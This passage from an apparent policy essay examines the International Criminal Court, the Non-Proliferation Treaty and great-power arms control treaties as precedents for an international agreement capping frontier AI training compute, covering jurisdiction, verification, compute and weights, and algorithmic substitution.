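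The leading states have also found some common ground against the Court. After a summit in November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States adopted a declaration that stressed state consent and the immunity of officials, and said the Court and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch. China and the United States, which have trouble agreeing to limit their own AI, might agree more easily to oppose an outside body that tried to limit it.

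### What the warrants changed

The Court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. That August, Putin joined a summit in Johannesburg by video. South Africa, a party to the Statute, had worried for months about its duty to arrest him, and its government was openly looking for a way to avoid having to do so. Putin also stayed away from the November 2024 G20 summit in Brazil, another party, but that absence is weaker evidence of constraint because he had skipped the 2022 G20 summit in Indonesia, a non-party, before there was any warrant.

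Putin visited two parties, Mongolia in 2024 and Tajikistan in 2025 and 2026, and neither arrested him. Benjamin Netanyahu, for whom the Court issued a warrant in November 2024 over the war in Gaza, went to Hungary in April 2025. The Coalition for the ICC's *Victims lose out as Hungary withdraws from the ICC Rome Statute* calls his welcome there an open defiance of Hungary's obligations. The Court found all three governments in breach, but it cannot fine them. It can refer a breach to the assembly of parties, which also has few ways to punish it. Netanyahu has still taken some precautions. In September 2025, his plane took a longer route to New York that avoided French and Spanish airspace.

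The warrants therefore made travel harder and probably embarrassed some hosts, but they had much less visible effect on the wars. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine two years after Putin's warrant, and Israel's campaign in Gaza continued for most of the year after Netanyahu's. Russia has returned some Ukrainian children, often through mediators such as Qatar, but nobody can show that the warrant caused the returns.

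Former leaders are easier to arrest. Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the Court in 2019 but is now on trial in The Hague, because the Court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. Philippine police arrested Duterte in 2025, after he had fallen out with the family then in power. Putin and Netanyahu would face the same risk only after a similar change in their governments.

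### Who joins, and whether they kill fewer civilians

Peaceful countries risk little by joining the Court, because their officials are unlikely to commit the crimes it tries. This selection effect would explain why Scandinavian countries were enthusiastic. It does not explain why governments with violent recent histories joined. In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, Simmons and Danner (2010) compared states' decisions to ratify, taking into account whether each state had recently had an internal conflict and whether its domestic institutions could hold its leaders to account.

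"Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court," a 2010 paper by Beth Simmons and Allison Danner, found that among countries with a recent conflict, unaccountable autocracies were more likely to join than democracies, other things being equal. It explains joining as a way for a government to commit itself. A dictator's promise to rebels to stop massacres is hard to believe, but it is more credible if breaking it could lead to a trial in The Hague. A democracy with working courts needs this less. Ratification was also associated with tentative steps toward peace in the countries whose governments were least able to make such promises believable.

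Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin disagreed in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013). They found that peaceful democracies were the most likely to join, while autocracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to stay out. If they are right, the selection effect explains much of the Court's membership. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are leaving under military juntas, which gives this view some support because it shows that a government that joined could not bind whoever overthrew it.

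Whether the Court changes behaviour is a separate question. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied the intentional killing of civilians in countries with recent civil wars. They compared governments and rebel groups across countries to see whether killing fell where prosecution was more likely, for instance because the state had ratified the Statute. Their argument allows for two costs, the punishment itself and the loss of support at home or abroad. In simplified form, a leader holds back when

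*G* < *pF* + *S*,

where *G* is what the leader expects to gain from the crime, *p* the chance of conviction, *F* the cost of punishment and *S* the expected social cost. If *F* is 100 and *p* is 2%, the threat of trial adds only 2 to the price of an atrocity, and most of the deterrence has to come from *S*.

Jo and Simmons concluded that the Court deters some governments, as well as rebels who want to look legitimate, though on average the effect was stronger on governments. The Court's involvement also prompted weak but noticeable reforms in Uganda, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. By then the prosecutor had indicted just over 35 people, so the chance of prosecution was small nearly everywhere. Jo and Simmons later published a correction to the article. ORG's *Deterring Atrocities* describes replies from other scholars, some of whom doubted that deterrence was possible or saw gaps in the analysis,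 while others added supporting evidence. Governments that already intended to kill fewer civilians may also have been more willing to ratify.

Neither study provides much evidence about powerful non-parties. The United States and China have had no recent civil war, so they are not the kind of country Jo and Simmons examined. The closest cases are Sudan and Libya, which never joined and came before the Court only because the Security Council referred them. Jo and Simmons report that the Court had little effect in either. Both are far weaker than the United States or China, which would face an even smaller *p* because they could veto any referral. The hand-tying that Simmons and Danner describe would also work poorly for them, since a promise backed by a court is less convincing from a government that can sanction the court.

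### What an AI agreement could borrow

Suppose 100 states, without the United States and China, agreed to cap training compute and copied the Court's territorial rule. If an American company broke the cap in a Texas data center, the new body would have no jurisdiction because the conduct took place entirely inside a non-party, as with persecution inside China in the table above. If a Chinese company broke the cap in a rented data center in Malaysia, and Malaysia was a party, the body would have jurisdiction. But the companies could avoid this by training at home, where most of the known computing power already is.

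The rule would reach further if it applied to harm instead of training. If an American model helped someone attack a hospital network in Spain, the harm would fall on a party's territory, and a prosecutor could act after the attack, much as the Court acts over crimes in Ukraine. The prospect of a trial might make developers more careful about ordinary damage. But a trial would be of little use after a disaster large enough to threaten whole countries, which is what a cap on training is mainly meant to prevent.

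Personal liability might deter company executives more than it deters presidents. Executives travel, own property abroad and have no army to protect them, so a warrant that was only a nuisance to Putin could seriously disrupt their work. But the Court's founders were dealing with acts such as torture and mass murder that nearly every government already considered criminal, while governments do not agree that training a large model is wrong. The leading states also treat AI as a matter of national security, and the exception for aggression suggests that even the Court's supporters hesitate to prosecute outsiders for national security decisions. The United States would probably defend the head of OpenAI at least as firmly as it defends its soldiers.

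Complementarity is the part of the design most worth copying. Under an AI agreement, each state could test its own developers' models, and outside inspectors would step in only if those tests were missing or not genuine. This would address one of McBride and Thierer's objections to inspection, that companies would routinely have to hand their code to foreigners. But complementarity did not persuade the United States to join the Rome Statute, because the Court still decides whether a national process is genuine. An AI agreement would also need a shorter timetable than the Court's. A six-month deferral is tolerable when the evidence concerns a massacre from years ago, but in AI it could use up most or all of the American lead over China.

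An AI body would also be more exposed to retaliation than the Court is. The Court can run its trials without Microsoft, at some cost and inconvenience. Inspectors testing the most capable models would need advanced chips, cloud services and access to the models, and the United States could cut off most of these in a day.

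## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the strongest states privileged terms

The United States has opposed the International Criminal Court for more than two decades, but it helped write the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and has worked hard to keep it in force. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, aims to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. Its 191 parties include the five states that had already tested a bomb when it was written: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Those five could join and keep their weapons, at least for the time being, while every other state that joins promises never to have any.

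### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in October 1964, was the last to qualify. The date had passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to meet it.

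| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not make, receive or seek help to make nuclear weapons |
| III | Must not export nuclear material or equipment to other states unless safeguards cover it | The same, and must accept safeguards on all their own nuclear material |
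| IV | May use nuclear energy peacefully and must help others to do so | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament | The same |
| IX | Tested before 1967 | Did not |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | The same |

Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations. A state without nuclear weapons declares its uranium and plutonium to the agency. Inspectors then audit the accounts, measure samples, and put seals and cameras on the stores to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, which is 25 kilograms for weapons-grade uranium. The treaty doesn't require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to give inspectors this access, although each has volunteered some civilian sites.

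Articles IV and VI make much looser promises to the states without nuclear weapons than those states make in Article II. Ford (2014), a former American diplomat, explains in *Evaluating the NPT* that some governments wanted to tie their own restraint to particular steps of disarmament, or to oblige states with nuclear technology to share it. The American and Soviet negotiators, who led the drafting, refused to make the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states conditional on each other, and the sharing proposals also failed. Article VI therefore requires negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline and names no specific weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring those negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion is not binding.

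Article VIII also gives each of the five nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments, which need the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five. The other parties therefore cannot end the five states' special status on their own.

A party can leave the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests and explains those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The withdrawal does not depend on their accepting the explanation. The Council could respond with sanctions, but any of its five permanent members could veto them, and those members are the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

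### The states outside

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Because of its cut-off date, they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, after giving up their bombs, as South Africa did in 1991. India has long called the treaty discriminatory.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said that only one day remained. Other governments replied that it had to give a new three months' notice. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. The dispute has had little practical effect. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors by January 2003, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

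### Did the treaty restrain states without the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Four states had nuclear weapons in 1963, and nine have them now. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no state has managed to build a weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards.

The ten-state example shows why this record is not enough. A government with no interest in a bomb loses nothing by joining, and it gains access to nuclear technology and a good reputation. Another may join reluctantly, under pressure from allies, and then find that inspections make a secret program too risky. A third may join under one leader and regret it under the next. All three look the same in the data, and the second and third have good reason to claim no interest in a bomb.

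Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, and used this estimate with other variables to gauge how much the country wanted nuclear weapons. They then paired members with non-members that were similar on these measures. In the matched sample, members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

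CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most advanced attempt so far but questions whether it fully removes the selection effect, because governments hide their wish for a bomb. For a rough sense of how much they would have to hide, suppose the treaty did nothing, and governments secretly set on a bomb pursued one in 20% of years while all others did so in 1%. To produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's two figures, the first group would have to make up about 30% of non-members but only 1% of members. That is a very large difference between countries matched for similarity. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests also suggest that only a large hidden factor could reverse their result, though a smaller one could mean that the treaty's real effect was well below what the two figures imply. Of 13 statistical studies that they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less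 proliferation, and seven found mixed results or nothing significant.

Ford, who spoke two years before their study came out, went through the known weapons programs and gave the treaty little credit for ending them:

- In Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, American pressure made a bomb less attractive and American protection made it less necessary.
- South Africa's white minority government wanted to get rid of its weapons before it handed over power.
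- Argentina and Brazil stopped after their military governments fell and their rivalry faded.
- Libya gave up its program because it wanted an end to sanctions and Muammar Qaddafi feared Saddam Hussein's fate.

In Ford's account, joining the treaty mostly recorded decisions that governments had already made for other reasons. He still thinks the treaty helped somewhat, partly because safeguards made cheating harder and more expensive. His list of abandoned programs also misses any government that never started one because it expected inspectors to catch it.

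Scholars who credit American power disagree about how it worked. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* concludes from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that a protector may have to threaten to abandon its ally as well as promise to protect it. Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* examines West Germany, Japan and South Korea. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*, the book finds that coercion mattered less than people assume, and that economic or technological dependence on the United States did more to stop a program. Nicholas Miller makes the case for sanctions, and the reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, largely accept it.

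American leniency does not settle the matter either. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) note in *A subtle call to greatness* that during the Cold War the United States kept workable relations with several countries suspected of building bombs, including India, Israel and South Africa, because it thought them useful against communism. It ignored Pakistan's program because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. All four countries built weapons while they were outside the treaty and under less American pressure than they might have faced, so either condition could explain the outcome.

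Pressure and the treaty probably worked best together. South Korea ratified in 1975 while the United States was pushing it to drop a weapons program, and inspectors could then check whether it was meeting its legal duty under the treaty. The inspections had serious gaps. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been working toward a bomb, partly at sites next to buildings that the IAEA was inspecting. The agency had mostly been checking what governments declared. It then began to look for undeclared activity as well, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Well over a hundred countries have since accepted one, although the treaty does not require it.

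The treaty probably constrained some states without nuclear weapons, though by less than the drop from 6.65% to 1.14%, and with a lot of help from the United States.

### Did it restrain the five?

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. The estimates below come from the same source, and some of the trends come from SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

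| State | All warheads, early 2026 | Usable warheads | Trend in usable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | Roughly stable, may be growing |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | Shrinking slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing faster than any other |
| France | 370 | 290 | Stable, but the president ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | Likely to grow |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 510 | 510 | Growing, except in Israel |

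The treaty does not explain the timing of the 83% cut well. The American arsenal peaked in 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature. The world total kept rising for 16 years after the treaty took effect, and most of the fall came in the 1990s. Ford attributes the cuts to the end of the Cold War. The United States and Russia, which had separate agreements with each other, made most of the cuts. Britain, France and China, which had no such agreements, are all adding warheads or planning to. The world total still falls each year only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they had already retired, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising.

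China matters most here because it is one of the two leading states in AI. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields. If it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will still have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia now has ready for use. China has therefore argued that the biggest arsenals should shrink first. At the 2026 Review Conference, its delegate dismissed an American proposal for multilateral arms control talks as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). China could make much the same argument about a cap on training compute.

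The parties hold a review conference every five years to assess how the treaty is working. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed outcome. The immediate dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted on a line stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus. He then tried to save an agreement on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

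The changes to the draft are better evidence about Article VI than the final collapse. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals, even though the United States, China and Russia were criticising one another in public. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including no first use of nuclear weapons, a halt to producing material for bombs, criticism of the modernisation of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. A reference to human control over nuclear weapons was also removed. The United States tried to remove a passage urging the five to ratify the ban on nuclear tests, but the other parties kept it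 in.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty agree more readily on duties for other countries than on duties for themselves. Article VI commits them to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith, but it is hard to identify any warhead that one of them gave up because of that commitment.

### Why the strongest states joined

The treaty required little of the United States and the Soviet Union and protected an advantage they already had. China's 1964 nuclear test surprised both and helped persuade them to work together against further spread. Each new nuclear power would have made wars harder to control and allies harder to influence. Under the treaty, most of the world gave up the option of having nuclear weapons, while the superpowers agreed not to supply them to other countries, which neither much wanted to do.

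Even the promise in Article I not to transfer nuclear weapons is open to interpretation. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, and its planning has long allowed for allied aircraft to deliver such weapons in a war. It says this is consistent with Article I because it keeps control of the bombs in peacetime. Several states attacked the practice at the 2026 conference, but the final draft did not mention it.

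Article I may have constrained China somewhat more. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and it denounced the treaty for years before joining in 1992. In 1996, after a dispute with the United States over a sale of magnets for Pakistani centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium), China promised not to help nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards. This was a real change in policy, but it came four years after China joined and under the threat of American sanctions, so membership alone had not been enough.

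The terms became permanent in 1995. The treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties could extend it for a fixed time or forever. Many states wanted to make the extension depend on progress toward disarmament. Craig and colleagues describe how the United States and its allies defeated them by pressing governments one at a time and splitting the opposition, which had become easier once the Soviet Union no longer existed to protect waverers. Craig and colleagues argue that the United States mainly wanted to keep its freedom of action, since every new nuclear power would be one more country it could not easily coerce. If it had just believed that fewer bombs make everyone safer, they say, it could have won the vote more easily by recommitting to disarmament. The United States may have had both motives, but either way, the non-nuclear states gave up the threat of letting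 the treaty expire, which was their best means of holding the five nuclear states to Article VI.

### What an AI treaty would have to count

An AI version of the treaty would let the leading states keep building the most capable systems. Other states would promise not to build them and would accept inspections, and in return they would get access to AI for civilian use. Inspectors' ability to check that promise would depend on what they had to look for.

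| | Hard to make? | Can inspectors count it? | Can an owner copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium or plutonium | Yes, it takes large and specialised plants | Yes, by weight | No |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, few factories can | Yes, but the count does not show what the chips are doing | No |
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | Yes, the first time | Barely | Yes, within hours |
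| Algorithms (methods for training and running models) | Sometimes, though a small team may be enough | No | Yes, by reading a paper or hiring its author |

Of the inputs to AI, chips are the most like fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws partly on the NPT and the IAEA for a plan to halt training above a set amount of compute. The plan would control chips at the factory, in distribution and at the point of use, with a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers and limits on production. McBride and Thierer's objection that AI lacks scarce, bulky materials for inspectors to watch is therefore only partly right.

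But inspectors can learn more from uranium than from a chip. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% of the isotope that makes a bomb possible, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%, so a laboratory test can usually tell them apart. A chip that trains a medical model is physically the same as one that trains a model for hacking, and a model built for civilian use may already be dangerous. The nuclear distinction is also weaker than it looks, because the same centrifuges can make both kinds of uranium. Ford complains that many states now read Article IV as a right to enrich uranium, which brings them close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

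Better algorithms would also weaken any limit on chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, and the treaty holds other states to a tenth of the compute the leading states had used for their best models when it was signed. The other states could match those models in about 15 months without breaking the treaty. To keep them below that level, the limit would also have to fall sixfold each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly revise the threshold, using broad tests of ability to measure how much less compute a given performance now takes. A government might accept one limit but refuse to commit to lower ones later.

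### A cut-off date for a moving frontier

The treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon status worked because the ability to build a bomb lasts. A bomb design from 1966 still works, and the sixth state to test a nuclear device, India, did not do so until 1974. An AI treaty could likewise give privileges to any state whose companies had trained a model above some threshold before, say, January 2026. The United States and China would qualify under almost any threshold. France or South Korea might qualify under a low one, so their diplomats would surely argue for that.

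A right to have the best models of January 2026 would soon be worth little. Raschka estimates that the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed ones. A state in the lower tier could therefore stop training and still have models close to the frontier, unless the treaty also stopped the leading developers from publishing their weights.

That ban would be the AI counterpart of Article I, but it would require the leading states to give up more than Article I did. Neither superpower made a practice of exporting bombs, whereas Moonshot releases its weights publicly. China would have to end a practice that has won its companies users abroad and supports its claim to share the technology. American developers mostly keep their best weights private and sell access, so they would lose less if the ban covered only weights. Negotiators could also ban the sale of access, but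 the leading states would then give up much of the income that pays for their models.

### Who would inspect whom

Under the NPT, inspectors go to the states without nuclear weapons because the treaty's main purpose is to stop more states from acquiring them. If an AI treaty copied that rule and exempted the United States and China, its inspectors would see only about a tenth of the known supercomputer capacity in the UN panel's count. Such inspections might help if the main danger is that a terrorist group or a reckless government gets hold of a powerful system, but the inspectors would be in the wrong countries if the main danger is that a leading developer loses control of its own model or that the two leading states race each other into a disaster.

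People who favor a two-tier system reasonably answer that stopping the spread makes other problems easier. Two governments can bargain over a limit more easily than ten, and each would accept less restraint if it expected a third builder to take its place. The leading states would also be more likely to join a treaty that protects their lead than one that removes it. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a version that gives more to the lower tier, in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and keep the technology away from states that refused the rules. This goes further than the NPT, because the strong states would regulate themselves from the start.

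Al Ramiah and colleagues go further still and call for a worldwide pause on training above the threshold. They borrow the NPT's controls on material but leave out the privileges that made the treaty attractive to the strongest states.

The states in the lower tier would have good reasons to refuse, or at least to demand more than they did in 1968. Most of them did not want the weapon they gave up then, but a limit on AI could deprive them of growth, better medicine and a say over systems their own citizens use every day. Most governments at the United Nations have already said that their first priority is building their own capacity. They have also seen how the five nuclear-weapon states treated Article VI, and how little the others could do about it after 1995. Iran's experience may worry some of them. Two nuclear-armed states attacked its safeguarded sites while it was still a party to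 the treaty, though the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea, which left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, has not suffered a comparable attack.

A cautious government in the lower tier would therefore ask for terms the NPT lacks. It might want a guaranteed amount of computing power instead of Article IV's vague promise to share, a treaty that ends unless both tiers vote to renew it, and inspections in the United States and China as well as in lower-tier states. The United States and China could probably provide the computing power. The other two terms would remove much of what attracted the five nuclear-weapon states to the NPT.

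The two leading states might not want the upper tier on the same terms either. The United States already restricts chip sales abroad through its own export controls, so it needs a treaty less than the superpowers did in 1968, and signing one would mean recognising China as an equal. China presents itself as the champion of countries that want access to AI, so joining a treaty that limits them would be awkward. But it made a similar change of position in 1992, when it joined the NPT as one of the five privileged states.

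## Agreements that rival powers make with each other

The NPT mainly limits countries without nuclear weapons. Twice in the last century, though, the strongest military powers negotiated limits on themselves with the rivals they were arming against, first on battleships and later on long-range nuclear weapons. A limit on the most capable AI would need the same kind of agreement between the United States and China.

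### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more battleships. A 1916 program would have given the United States the world's most powerful fleet by the mid-1920s. Japan wanted sixteen modern capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the day), and its navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building capital ships, and he read out the names of ships they should scrap.

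Those three powers, France and Italy signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. It set these limits:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty also banned nearly all new capital ships for ten years and limited any later ones to 35,000 tons each.

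Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States got rid of 26 capital ships, Britain 24 and Japan 16, counting those still under construction. Fifteen of the American ships were old and would have gone soon anyway, and the other eleven were unfinished. One of the unfinished ships, the battleship *Washington*, was about three-quarters complete when the navy sank it as a target in 1924. Sinking a ship that was mostly paid for is good evidence that the treaty constrained the United States. However, measuring the treaty's effect against the full building plans overstates it, because Congress was tired of paying for battleships, Britain was deep in debt, and Japan probably could not have afforded its sixteen ships.

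Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables and knew that its delegates would settle for less. In return, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, a larger American fleet would have had trouble fighting in Japanese waters, so the 5:3 ratio was less unequal than it looked. The two-builder model suggests this kind of concession when a limit burdens one side more than the other.

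The treaty capped the size of cruisers, the next largest type of warship, at 10,000 tons, but not their number. The navies soon began building cruisers up to that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop them because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. The navies also put some of their effort into aircraft carriers, since the original treaty let them convert a few unfinished capital ships into carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

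Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which ended two years later. Japan had already seized Manchuria, and naval officers who resented the ratio had gained influence in Tokyo. The navy had started designing the battleship *Yamato*, at about 64,000 tons, before the government gave notice. The United States had not built up to its own limits, and Congress did not authorize it to do so until 1934, so for much of the treaty's life Congress restrained the American navy more than the treaty did.

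### From SALT to New START

In 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union was far behind and refused because a freeze would have kept it at a disadvantage. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles, and the two governments reached their first agreements within three years.

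| Agreement | Main limits | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defense sites each, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors | The United States closed its only site in 1976 and left the treaty in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A freeze on missile launchers, at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union | Launcher numbers leveled off, but warheads multiplied |
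| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, later 2,250 | It never entered into force, but both sides mostly observed it until the United States abandoned it in 1986 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Between 1990 and 2001, American warheads fell from 10,563 to 5,949, and Soviet, later Russian, warheads from 10,271 to 5,518 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Between 2011 and 2018, American warheads fell from 1,800 to 1,350 and Russian ones from 1,537 to 1,444 |

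The warhead counts for the last two treaties follow each treaty's own rules, so they are not comparable with each other.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses because a defense gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. If an interceptor costs more than the warhead it stops, the attacker can always overwhelm the defender for less money, and both end up poorer and no safer. Each side gained by not building defenses, as long as the other did the same. The Nixon administration had planned as many as twelve missile defense sites. It might not have finished them, since the Senate came within one vote of blocking the program in 1969, but the treaty kept both countries to very small defenses for 30 years.

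SALT I worked less well because it limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles and left one on each of the rest, which raised the total from 1,000 warheads to 2,100 without adding any silos. The Soviet Union also put multiple warheads on its missiles a few years later.

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, probably caused only some of the first large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union fell apart five months after signing it, and in the same year the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

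New START required smaller reductions than its name suggests, particularly from Russia, which was already below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads when the treaty took effect. The United States had to cut its deployed warheads, but it could do much of this by moving them into storage, and it could later redeploy them.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. Trump said that sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 he called for a new and better one. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, notes that the treaty had no successor and that its end left the two largest nuclear arsenals without formal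 monitoring for the first time in decades. Either country can now put stored warheads back on its missiles without breaking an agreement.

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but set no limits. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing the risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper also argues that three-way arms negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two, an objection much like the one that defeated Johnson's freeze.

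### When rivals limit themselves

Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues attribute the successes partly to mutual trust at a time when both sides felt vulnerable. They seem right about vulnerability, but the role of trust is more doubtful. Nixon signed the SALT agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Wan and colleagues also suggest that rivals built lasting inspection systems when each had much to lose if the other cheated secretly and had no other way to detect it. That explanation does not depend on trust and fits the history better.

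The naval and nuclear agreements had few parties, which made it easier to strike a bargain and to notice who was breaking it. An AI agreement could also have few parties, because the United States and China host about 90% of known supercomputer capacity. But a third power can later make a two-party agreement less attractive. American interest in renewing nuclear limits with Russia alone has weakened as China's arsenal has grown. A US-China cap on AI would face the same problem if it were low enough for companies in, say, France or South Korea to reach it.

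Rough parity also helped, though the Washington Treaty shows that it is not necessary. The United States could probably have outbuilt everyone in 1922, but it gave up that lead because it was expensive and voters did not want to pay for it. Whether the stronger side expects to keep its lead, and at what cost, may matter more than the size of the lead.

President Trump expects the United States to keep its lead in AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more, while the independent estimates and CAISI's range from about three to eight months. Better measurements might not change his policy. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear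 answer. If no lead is large enough, the United States will always have a reason to put off a joint limit.

Negotiators also need something to count. Battleships took years to build in shipyards where foreign attachés could learn about them, and satellites could photograph missile silos. AI chips and large data centers are countable too, but companies could respond to a cap on training compute by improving their algorithms or by using more compute to run each model.

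How much this matters depends on how good the substitute is. A cruiser was a poor substitute for a battleship, so the Washington Treaty still reduced naval power even though it set off a cruiser race. Extra warheads were an excellent substitute for extra missiles, so SALT I did little to reduce the destruction either side could cause. Suppose training compute would otherwise triple each year and better algorithms make each unit of compute six times as productive. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 18-fold a year. If a treaty freezes training compute, effective compute still grows sixfold. On the logarithmic scale that researchers usually use, progress continues at

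ln 6 / ln 18 ≈ 0.62

of its former speed. Such a treaty would slow AI by more than a third but would not come close to stopping it. It might do somewhat better than this in practice, because companies also need compute to test new algorithms.

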